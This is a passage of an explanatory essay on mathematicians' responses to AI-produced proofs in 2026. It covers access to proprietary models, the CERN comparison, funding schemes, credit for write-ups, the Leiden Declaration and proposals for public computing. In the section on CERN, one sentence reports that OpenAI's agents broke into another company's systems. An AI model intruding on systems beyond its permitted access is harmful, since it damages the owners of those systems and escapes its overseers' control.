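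The Society's policy dates from November 2025, before the famous results of 2026. In June, its notice about the Leiden Declaration directed readers to the existing policy. The International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics issued a statement on AI, discovery and trust on 24 September, and the arXiv announced an updated "rate limit policy" in October. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) cites both. A rate limit presumably caps how many papers a person can submit in a given period. This protects the moderators, but it does not stop people from submitting papers they do not understand.

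Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, makes a more radical proposal, in which papers would exist mainly to help people understand mathematics and a "Mathematical Universal Machine" would measure progress. Journals could then select the best explanations instead of competing to publish the hardest theorems, but hiring committees would still need to know who wrote the explanations.

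### Jobs and money

The academic job market in the United States was already shrinking before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation had reduced federal funding for mathematics research by roughly 72 per cent. Leading research universities were admitting 15 per cent fewer PhD students this autumn, the second consecutive decline, and George Washington University's mathematics doctorate was taking no funded students. Committees therefore have fewer places to give just as they are losing their usual evidence about candidates. These figures do not show that AI has destroyed jobs in mathematics.

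Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect that jobs will survive. Students will probably still want human teachers, since they kept coming to lectures after excellent free ones appeared online. Some posts depend on donations that universities generally cannot spend on anything else. AI safety may create new work for mathematicians, and those who leave universities have historically found good jobs.

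The arguments about teaching and donations are convincing for the next few years, because universities change slowly. But they apply mostly to existing posts, and a department can shrink by not replacing people who retire. Jobs outside universities are less secure than they used to be, because banks and software companies can use AI for the analytical work they once hired mathematicians to do.

Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, is more cheerful about mathematics without professional posts. He welcomed the Jacobian counterexample as a return to the age of the "gentleman scientist", the wealthy amateur who paid for his own research. AI does let more amateurs take part, but a student who needs a salary could not spend three to five years learning a difficult subject without pay.

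## Could OpenAI and Anthropic control access to mathematics?

Infobae, drawing on The Observer, reports that the London meeting was held because of a fear that OpenAI and Anthropic would control who could see the mathematics their models discover. The mathematicians it quotes had several different worries. A company might hide its results, sell them, or publish them but limit access to the models that find them. It might also choose which mathematicians write the results up, and so who gets much of the credit. There is much more evidence for some of these fears than for others.

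The University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration had already asked in June what happens if a proprietary AI model, not a person, produces a proof.

### Martin Bridson's argument

Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, fears that, in the long term, knowledge will be "hoarded behind paywalls". At present, someone who wants to understand a theorem can read the paper or ask its author. If a company's model proved the theorem and the company kept the proof private, that person would have to pay for a chatbot to understand the research.

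Infobae reports that Bridson considers some secrets legitimate, such as a technique for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce, and that he thinks intellectual property deserves protection. But he finds private ownership of fundamental knowledge deeply objectionable. He also asks why the companies should decide who can use the most powerful models, and by what criteria.

Bridson's exceptions are hard to separate from the knowledge he wants to keep open. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to factorise the product of two large primes on an ordinary computer. Whether a fast way exists is a basic question about whole numbers. A company whose model found one would have discovered both fundamental mathematics and a code-breaking technique, and Bridson did not indicate whether openness or security should take priority.

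A company could also use the exception to justify keeping a whole model private, since a model that can prove deep theorems might find such a technique. OpenAI hinted at this kind of reasoning in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, where it wrote that discoveries in mathematics may have many applications, so deploying these abilities responsibly is important beyond mathematics.

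A company can own fundamental mathematics only by keeping it secret. Copyright does not cover the idea behind a proof, and patent law in Europe and the United States excludes pure mathematics, so once a proof is public, anyone can use the theorem without paying. Inventors can patent some applications, and MIT held an American patent on the RSA encryption algorithm until 2000.

### Two old secrets

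Mathematicians kept methods secret long before AI companies existed. In sixteenth-century Italy, they won money and teaching posts by beating rivals in public contests, so a method nobody else knew was very valuable. Scipione del Ferro of Bologna discovered how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q, where p and q are positive, and told only a few people, including his student Antonio Maria Fior.

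In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each man set the other 30 problems. All of Fior's problems were of del Ferro's type. Tartaglia worked out the method for himself shortly before the deadline and solved all 30 within a few hours. In modern notation, the solution is:

x = ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) + q/2) − ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) − q/2)

For x³ + 6x = 20, this gives about 2.732 − 0.732, which is 2. Anyone can check the answer, because 8 + 12 = 20, but the number 2 doesn't reveal the formula. Fior could therefore show off his answers and keep his method secret. OpenAI reveals much more than Fior did, because it publishes whole proofs, but it has also kept the system that produces them to itself.

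Isaac Newton developed calculus in the 1660s but published almost nothing about it for decades. In 1676 he sent Gottfried Leibniz a statement of his central problem, scrambled into a string of letters and numbers. Leibniz couldn't read it, but Newton could later use it to prove he had been first. Leibniz published his own version of calculus in 1684. When their supporters argued over who had been first, the Royal Society appointed a committee, which ruled in Newton's favor in 1712. Newton was the Society's president and secretly wrote much of the committee's report.

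Neither secret stopped someone else from making the same discovery. Today several companies are working on the same famous problems with similar models, so a company that hid a proof would probably be ahead by months, not decades. The committee of 1712 is also a reason to ask who appoints the people who judge or distribute a company's mathematics.

### Have the companies hidden their results?

The AI companies have made most of their announced results freely available. Anyone can read the Navier–Stokes paper and the October manuscripts, and download the code for the Riemann hypothesis. The main exception is the written Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI's committee did not sell but withheld for a month after the announcement. The delay damaged trust somewhat, and according to Hindustan Times, mathematicians at the London meeting did not feel that the companies were keeping their promises to be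 more transparent.

Outsiders cannot count the results that companies have never announced, but they can guess from the companies' incentives what kind these might be. A company gets publicity from a theorem about prime numbers only if it publishes the theorem, while a faster way to train AI models would be worth more as a secret. Hidden mathematics is therefore more likely to be useful algorithms than number theory or geometry, and Bridson might accept some of it as intellectual property. OpenAI did publish its faster method for multiplying matrices, but nobody had shown that the method saved time in practice.

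A paywall could also appear without any secrecy. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as code, with no version that a person could read. People used AI to turn the code into ordinary mathematical writing, so a mathematician who could not afford a strong model had the entire proof but no practical way to understand it. This is very close to the future Bridson described, in which people have to pay for a chatbot to understand research.

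This should be a milder problem than a hidden proof, because only one person has to pay for a readable account and post it for everyone else to read for free. Several such accounts of the Riemann proof existed within two weeks. But there may never be anyone willing to do this for an obscure theorem from the October release.

### Who can use the models

When OpenAI announced its proof, nobody outside the company could use the model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians can buy access to the public models, and some can get it free.

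OpenAI says it wants wide access. In July it introduced a programme for academics, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports is part of a $250 million initiative to support science. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) argues, as Bridson could have, that a handful of firms and wealthy laboratories should not keep the gains from the best models to themselves.

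The first round had 10,000 places for researchers at selected institutions. These institutions included the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in France, according to Research Information's *OpenAI launches free ChatGPT programme for 100,000 researchers*. Each successful applicant could invite up to four collaborators. By 10 August OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, which could have filled 65,000 places. It decided to hold a lottery among eligible applicants. If every applicant was eligible and wanted all five places, about 15 per cent could win.

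On 16 November OpenAI raised its target from 100,000 researchers to 200,000. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each gives a researcher and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus. Plus is cheaper than ChatGPT Pro, the service OpenAI used as a comparison for the computing behind its October results. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what participants type, which should reassure mathematicians who followed the Navier–Stokes dispute.

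The rules still exclude many people. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution and have written a qualifying paper in the past three years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026). Independent mathematicians such as Alessandro Masullo could not apply, nor could 16-year-old Cinna Davis. A doctoral student could get access only if a supervisor or colleague applied and shared a place with them.

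Access also depends on region. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College said that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply to use the companies' models, and that the same was true of most countries. Infobae does not say which scheme she meant. OpenAI's programme fits her description, because NDTV reports that about 20,000 researchers from only 33 countries had joined by mid-November. OpenAI now describes the offer as worldwide, but applicants must still meet its institutional and regional requirements.

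A mathematician in Bucharest who is excluded from a free scheme can still buy a subscription to the public models. But a subscription costs a larger share of a salary there than in London, and the difference grows as a project needs more computing.

Bridson's question about criteria has a different answer at each company. OpenAI decides which institutions and countries qualify, but a lottery or a queue gives it little chance to favour friendly mathematicians over critics. A queue does favour people who hear about the scheme early. Anthropic judges the science in its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers credit to use Claude for six months. It selects them for their contributions to science, the potential impact of their proposals and how much AI could speed up the work, according to WashU (2026). The programme concentrates on biology and the life sciences, though, and the student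 whose selection WashU reports is studying the use of AI in hospitals and clinics.

### Are open-weight models a way out?

Martin Hairer does not think open-weight models solve the problem, even though no company controls who runs them. According to Infobae, he said that these models do not compete with the most advanced ones, and that it is a huge problem for mathematicians if two American companies control one of the main tools of research.

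The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, are some months behind the leading models. The leading models solved about two-thirds of First Proof's research problems in June and 90 per cent in October. If open-weight models lag by as much in research mathematics as in other subjects, one that was six months behind in December would solve roughly two-thirds.

So Hairer is right about races. A mathematician using a model from last summer would usually lose to a company using one from this winter, as Julia Stadlmann's three-day record for prime gaps suggests. But a model from six months ago is still very useful for finding relevant papers, checking an argument or explaining a proof. A company also cannot raise the price of a model people have already downloaded, or take it away. The largest downloadable models need expensive hardware, but a university or a national computing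 centre could share it among its researchers.

Hairer's count of two companies is a little low. Google released six papers of new results in November, and Axiom, a much smaller company, improved Stadlmann's record within days. But both are also American, so they do little to address his worry about dependence on one country.

The public models have also improved quickly. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model, for its own record on prime gaps, and Davis works with its successor. If this continues, mathematicians who cannot use today's internal models will have something comparable fairly soon, although the companies will have newer internal models by then and the gap may never close.

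### The comparison with CERN

Bridson compared the AI models to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He pointed out that a research board advised by scientific committees decides who has access at CERN.

Physicists who want to run an experiment there submit a proposal. A committee of specialists examines whether the physics is worthwhile and the equipment would work, then advises the board. If the board approves, the group builds its detector, largely with money from its members' own institutions and countries. The biggest experiments have thousands of members. A university can apply to join one of these collaborations later and, if admitted, its physicists share the data.

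More than twenty member states pay for the CERN laboratory itself, roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and their delegates sit on its governing council. Romania has been a member since 2016, so Romanian physicists have a place at CERN by right. Investors and customers pay for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and no public body funds them in return for a say in who uses them. OpenAI consults mathematicians through AGMAI, the independent advisory group, but AGMAI can only advise and cannot make decisions as CERN's council does. The group's subjects include how to review and share results and how OpenAI's tools can support research, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026).

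CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, a duty the companies do not have. This is close to Bridson's principle about fundamental knowledge. In practice, though, the large collaborations keep most of their data to themselves for several years before releasing it, and CERN ended its co-operation with Russia in 2024. Public control of an AI model would therefore not guarantee that everyone could use it, or use it immediately.

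The comparison is weakest on what is scarce. The collider's beams cross at four points, so there is room for only a few large detectors and somebody has to choose between proposals. A trained AI model can run in many copies at once, but computing is scarce, and mathematicians need very different amounts of it. The average result in OpenAI's October release used perhaps $100 to $1,000 of computing. For the Navier–Stokes proof, NPR estimated $6–10 million, while Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) gives $15–20 million, a figure that may include the other problems OpenAI's agents attempted.

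Bridson's comparison is convincing for very large AI projects. An effort with 10,000 agents is like an experiment at CERN because few people can run one and the choice of problem affects everyone else in the field. Public supercomputing centres already use expert panels to allocate time on their machines, and the same arrangement could work for these projects. A scientific committee isn't needed to allocate $100 of computing, which a company can sell to anyone and a university can subsidise.

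It does not show how mathematicians could obtain such a right over machines they have not paid for. A company may also have safety reasons to refuse access, which CERN's committees rarely have to consider because a collider cannot be used to break into computers. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems. An independent committee for AI access would need members who understand computer security as well as mathematics.

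### The Simons Foundation fund

An independent foundation already has some control over the companies' money. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics in the United States, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians navigate the rise of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed $5 million. The other $5 million presumably comes from the foundation, since Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) describes the total as a joint commitment by all three.

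Infobae describes the fund as a way to give some researchers access to the companies' models. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reproduces the companies' statements, which give more prominence to workshops, conferences and lectures where mathematicians would assess AI-assisted results, learn to use the tools and develop shared standards. Both companies have also promised models and computing to researchers the foundation supports in mathematics and other basic sciences.

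Anthropic's $5 million contribution consists of "funding, compute, and Claude access", so the cash must come to less than $5 million. OpenAI lists access to its models separately from its $5 million.

The foundation manages the money and chooses who receives it, partly through an open call for proposals. Its president, David Spergel, said that mathematicians should lead the discussion of how to evaluate and use these tools, "not any single company or institution". The arrangement is a small part of an answer to Bridson's question, because the companies provide the resources but don't pick the recipients. However, they still decide which models to offer, and they can decline to contribute again.

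On 19 October the Simons Foundation invited applications for its *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026). This is probably at least part of the promised open call, and it is for institutes, not individual mathematicians. Applications closed on 1 December. The foundation does not appear to have announced any awards yet, but it has had little time to review the proposals.

At the prices in the NPR and Truthout estimates, the whole $15 million would pay for at most two Navier–Stokes efforts, and perhaps not even one. It could instead pay for at least 15,000 attempts of the kind that produced most of the October release, or for many workshops. People are much further behind in understanding results than in producing them, so workshops are probably the better use of the money. The foundation is a sensible choice to run them because it helped fund the development of Lean before AI companies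 took much interest in research mathematics.

### Paying mathematicians to write up results

According to Infobae, Terence Tao told The Observer in October, before the London meeting, that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up solutions its models have found. He said this creates another problem because the company chooses who writes the paper.

The choice matters because most readers will learn about the result from that paper. Its author explains which ideas are new and which earlier mathematicians deserve credit, and will probably be invited to speak about the result. The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof found that it had not properly credited earlier work. Someone paid by the company might also have pointed this out, but would have had less reason to insist. Whoever writes the paper also sees the solution before anyone else and can start thinking about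 the next problem while other specialists may still be working on the one Claude has solved.

Paying mathematicians to explain a machine's proof is not wrong in itself. The work is hard, universities barely reward it, and a young mathematician without a permanent post might be glad of the money. AGMAI asked companies to fund such work, on the condition that independent institutions allocate the money. Anthropic's contribution to the Simons Foundation fund meets that condition, but the arrangement Tao described does not.

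OpenAI has the same power to choose who explains its results even when it isn't paying them, as with the computer scientists who are explaining its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But OpenAI published that proof on the day it announced the result, so any other computer scientist who disagreed with their explanation could write another.

Early publication would remove most of the difficulty at Anthropic as well. After Alpöge tweeted the Jacobian counterexample, several mathematicians published their own explanations within four days, and rival accounts of the Riemann proof appeared almost as fast. A company's chosen author has a real advantage only while the solution is private. Tao's reported remarks do not include names, fees or dates, so it is unclear how long Anthropic's writers have had that advantage. The remarks also do not cover whether the writers may publish criticism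 of the result.

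## What did the participants propose, and what was decided?

The London meeting on 29 October ended with no joint statement and no date for further talks with the AI companies, Infobae reports, citing The Observer. Plus Maths writes that the mathematicians met "to decide on their response" to AI. By that standard they decided nothing, although several said what they wanted the companies to change.

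### What people asked for

Press accounts attribute only a few requests to people at the meeting, and most are complaints that imply a remedy. Kevin Buzzard made his in a presentation. The others in this table come from Infobae, and the speakers may have made some of them to a reporter rather than on stage.

| Who | What they wanted | Who would have to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Keating | Companies should show their results in full | The companies | Nobody can compel them |
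| Martin Bridson | Fair criteria for access to the strongest models, as at CERN | The companies, or governments that pay for a share of the computing | The companies own the machines and may have safety reasons to refuse some users |
| Ana Caraiani | Access for countries that current schemes leave out | The companies | More applicants would compete for a limited number of free places |
| Kevin Buzzard | Companies should do the rest of the job, probably including a check that Lean code matches the written proof | The companies, with help from specialists | Comparing the two by hand is slow |

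Martin Hairer, by contrast, ruled out open-weight models as a remedy, saying they could not compete with the best models. The accounts do not record what he would prefer.

Keating's request needs a definition before anyone can hold a company to it. It could mean publishing only the proof, adding a readable explanation, or also disclosing how the model found the proof and which similar problems it failed to solve. AGMAI, the independent advisory group, had asked for all of this in September. Anthropic's release of the Riemann proof in November met only the narrowest definition, because the code was complete but came with just four pages of explanation.

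In November, after the meeting, Keating suggested large teams, Bryna Kra called for clearer proofs and Hugo Duminil-Copin described his hopes for teaching and public explanation, in interviews with The Guardian that Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος retells. Of the three, only Keating is known to have been in London. Kra also said that she wakes up every day wondering what has been solved now, which suggests that a detailed plan would have been hard to agree in October.

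### Did the lack of a statement matter?

The Royal Society meeting was never likely to produce a joint statement, because it lasted one day and had an audience of more than a thousand, including people who were excited about AI and at least one member of the Association for Human Mathematics. Harvard's summit the week before, which agreed on ten recommendations, was much smaller and lasted two days.

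Since June, mathematicians had already published the Leiden Declaration, the Fields medallists' letter, the emergency letter from the Society's fellows, AGMAI's recommendations and the association's attack on the October release. Another statement would have changed little unless a company had agreed to something in it.

The lack of a date for talks is more disappointing, because most of the requests in the table depend on the companies. AGMAI already gave mathematicians a way to reach OpenAI, but the biggest result since the meeting came from Anthropic, so an arrangement with OpenAI alone is only a partial solution.

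### What has followed

According to the description on Number 10, the Society's summary note of 16 November records views on "how mathematics may change and how the community might respond". The note does not commit the Society to acting on any of these views.

Richard DeMillo, who writes the blog Number 10, welcomed the note on 2 December as a sign that institutions now recognise a threat to the social side of mathematics. His blog builds on *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a 1979 paper he wrote with Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it, and that long formal proofs about computer programs would never get this attention.

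DeMillo also cites NASA's SIFT project, which tried in the 1980s to prove that a computer for controlling aircraft would work reliably. By his account, independent reviewers found gaps between the project's claims and what it had verified. DARPA, the American military's research agency, then stopped funding such work, he says, until researchers faced its limits. He says no public agency could do the same now, because private money pays for today's machine-checked proofs. A research council could set conditions for the mathematicians it funds, but these would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

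The companies' behaviour has changed a little. The physicists examining OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof are no longer withholding it, and Keating would presumably approve. But AGMAI and Peter Woit had also objected to the secrecy, so there is no good reason to credit the London meeting with the change.

The public explanation that Duminil-Copin hopes for has also begun on a small scale, without an agreement with an AI company. The University of Oxford, where both conveners work, scheduled a public lecture on the crisis by their colleague Alain Goriely for 3 December and plans to broadcast it online on 17 December. The university's announcement describes the upheaval as a threat to careers and long-standing research programmes, but also as an opening for learning, teaching and human creativity.

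### The Leiden Declaration

The Leiden Declaration had already given mathematicians a broader programme than anything the London meeting produced. Its central principle is that AI should add to human creativity in mathematics without replacing it. A group from 15 universities wrote the declaration and published it on 2 June, according to the University of Edinburgh. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that more than 150 professors backed it at the start, and Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that it had thousands of signatures by August.

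Besides advising researchers on disclosure, correctness and citation, the declaration asks professional bodies and funders to develop policies on AI in publishing and review while keeping their existing standards of scrutiny, according to the London Mathematical Society's notice. Its recommendations to policymakers cover regulation, public investment in infrastructure and the use of experts to assess claims about AI. Collas quotes the declaration's seventh recommendation, which gives mathematicians a responsibility "to support serious science journalism" and to explain AI-assisted results in public.

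Much of the declaration is about commercial pressure. It warns that companies have a strong incentive to overstate what their products can do and that they publicise results "on market timelines", faster than people can review them. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of its authors, told the news agency AFP that the main companies were in "a competition to the death" for investment and were using mathematics to attract it. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, endorsed the declaration and later joined AGMAI.

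The declaration also urged governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to Geo News. Fifteen weeks later, in September, the fellows who wrote to the Royal Society's president wanted government to hear nearly the opposite, that warnings about AI's dangers "must not be dismissed as 'hype'", Times Higher Education reports. Both messages are consistent with the declaration's advice to consult experts.

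The declaration also warned that AI could produce plausible but incorrect proofs that people would struggle to check. This is still a risk for results without a Lean proof, but most of the famous results of the autumn turned out to be correct. The warning that AI could undermine credit for earlier researchers has proved more accurate. The physicists examining the Yang–Mills proof found this problem, and the dispute over Navier–Stokes was largely about credit.

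In *The Leiden Declaration*, the critic profbachman asks what mathematicians should do if machines produce proofs that humans can't understand, a question that soon became important. In profbachman's example, the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 10 billion lines long, and reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take more than 300 years. The declaration doesn't say whether mathematicians should reject such a proof even if a computer has checked it, or what part it should play in their subject if they accept it.

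At that speed, the Lean code that Alpöge first released would take about 200 days to read and the shortest version 21 hours, though nobody could understand Lean code that fast. So the extreme case has not arrived, and it has turned out to be more urgent to decide what to do with proofs that are merely very hard to read. profbachman also thinks it odd that the declaration discusses AI's dangers to society but none of its wider benefits. This complaint about balance is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the recommendations on citation or disclosure.

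### The March paper and the Harvard report

Johan Commelin, Mateja Jamnik and colleagues had already called for change in March, before AI disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), they wrote that the speed and scale of AI meant mathematicians had to "reconsider the very intellectual basis of our discipline". Commelin had led a project to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean, and Jamnik is a computer scientist at Cambridge. Their co-authors include the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame and the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh.

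The paper covers values, practice, teaching, technology and ethics. It traces modern AI to twentieth-century work on computability and the foundations of mathematics, and argues that AI has moved beyond calculation and exhaustive checking to sophisticated deduction. In the proof of the four colour theorem, people supplied the argument and a computer only worked through the cases. Commelin and colleagues recognised that machines might soon supply the argument too, and this happened within two months.

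Their list of subjects partly overlaps with the London agenda. The Royal Society's short description of the meeting doesn't mention teaching or ethics, though speakers may have raised both. The March paper covers both, and the Leiden Declaration lists warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage as possible harms of AI.

Harvard CMSA's report has more practical detail than either programme or the press accounts of the London meeting. Besides changes to hiring and training, it recommends that mathematicians build connected, curated repositories of results and reusable libraries of formal mathematics. It also recommends giving credit to people who turn a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics. Finally, it recommends that mathematicians value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. This would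 benefit people like Julia Stadlmann, whose record for prime gaps lasted three days.

For large projects, the report suggests following the laboratory sciences, where a paper lists who did each part of the work, such as the investigation, analysis, validation and writing. If the authors did not divide the work clearly, they should all understand the paper in detail. The report also states that authors remain responsible for their claims even if Lean or another AI has checked them. Listing contributions would help with Keating's idea of large teams, because a young mathematician who spent two years explaining one part of the Riemann proof would have a clear record of that work.

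### What London added

The meeting added few new ideas to these programmes. The Leiden group had already raised the problem of proprietary models in June. By the end of October such models were producing major results, so Bridson and Caraiani could ask about specific models and countries. The Leiden recommendations on disclosure and citation mostly concern how people use AI and do not settle who should be allowed to use it.

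The meeting also made the debate more public, because anyone can watch the recording and judge what the speakers said. This matters when mathematicians disagree so much about the subject. In August, Monash Lens reported little consensus among them and quoted one who wrote that AI-assisted mathematics had set off a "profound spiritual crisis".

### The case for refusing AI

All these programmes assume that many mathematicians will use AI. Weinreich rejects this and calls for total opposition to AI, going further than the Association for Human Mathematics, whose "vegetarian" members can still use AI for some tasks.

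The most practical argument for refusing together to help AI companies is that it could give mathematicians some bargaining power. The companies use problems that mathematicians have posed, hire experts to write up solutions, and gain prestige when a famous professor praises the results. The Leiden Declaration seems to reflect an understanding of how much endorsement is worth. In June, Harris complained about an OpenAI video featuring Terence Tao and said it was not healthy to keep turning to one person as if he spoke for mathematics. If enough mathematicians withheld their help, a company might offer earlier publication or wider access to get it back.

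However, a boycott could not stop the AI companies from getting results, because the open problems are in published papers and the companies already employ mathematicians as good as Levent Alpöge and Jacob Tsimerman. Anyone who keeps using AI will often reach a result before the association's members. A boycott would also hurt a doctoral student far more than a professor with a permanent post.

András Juhász of the University of Oxford objects to the aim itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), published five days before the meeting, he admits that he too fears for his job, but he thinks many recent statements confuse that fear with the purpose of research and the value of mathematics in education. He thinks mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not unsolved problems "merely to protect a familiar way of working". For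 him, the goal is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

This is a strong argument against keeping problems for people to solve, but it doesn't count against Keating's or Bridson's views, because knowledge that a company keeps to itself is not public. Under Juhász's position, people who value the struggle more than the answer, like Naomi Sweeting, would also lose more than others, because the familiar way of working is much of what they value.

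*Math after AI*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, offers another reply to Weinreich, that any theorem might turn out to have applications. Its author is very probably Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who writes most of the blog's posts and has worked at OpenAI.

That reply succeeds against a ban on AI mathematics, because if an AI proof leads to a better medical scanner, it would be hard to tell patients to wait for a human proof. The reply is much less effective against people who only want to avoid using AI themselves. The companies will keep producing theorems either way, so the users of mathematics lose little if a thousand number theorists work without AI.

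The Leiden Declaration and the Harvard report both allow for limited refusal of this kind. The declaration advises researchers to consider the ethical consequences of their work and, "if necessary, withdraw from harmful work". The Harvard report recommends keeping opportunities to contribute that do not depend on AI tools. Chess organisers similarly ban computers from tournaments, and they can enforce the ban because a game lasts a few hours in a room with officials. A research project may take years and happens mostly at home, so a summer school could enforce a ban on computers more easily than a journal could enforce a ban on AI.

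### What mathematicians can do without the companies

Mathematicians can start explaining the published results without anyone's permission. After the withdrawals, OpenAI's October release had 719 manuscripts, fewer than the number of people who followed the London meeting in person or online. Those people's specialisms would not all match the papers, and a hard paper could occupy several people for months. But a profession of this size can manage that number of papers if someone organises the work and departments reward it.

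They can also write formal definitions before the companies need them. OpenAI's statement about Yang–Mills theory was too weak, and physicists had to devise stronger tests afterwards. If experts had already agreed on a formal statement, any company could have tried to prove it, and any reader could have checked whether the company had proved it. Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of open conjectures written in Lean, which shows that the approach is practical. Harvard recommended that subject experts guide such libraries, which would put mathematicians in charge of what the statements mean.

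A repository that no AI company controls is nearly as easy to begin, because storing a few thousand papers costs very little. The main expense would be paying people to sort the papers, record corrections and link each result to earlier work, year after year. A university could pay for a small version, but a complete one would need foundation or public money.

Shared computing needs public money, though possibly less than it seems. The British government has already paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips, each with about 96 gigabytes of fast memory. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would fit on 16 chips with memory to spare for running it. One per cent of the machine could run three copies, each serving many people at once. This would greatly help mathematicians who cannot afford a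 subscription. It would not satisfy Hairer, because the model would still be some months behind the best ones, and building a public model to match them would cost far more than any country spends on mathematics.

Full disclosure and access to the strongest models depend on the companies or on new laws, but mathematicians have some influence. OpenAI gave up its sponsorship of an event at Caltech after researchers objected, and it followed AGMAI's advice when that was easy or convenient. Journals and conferences could refuse to feature a result until the company has published the whole proof. If talks with the companies take place, a good first request would be the list of problems that each model tried and failed to solve, which a company could publish with almost no effort and nobody outside the company can work out.
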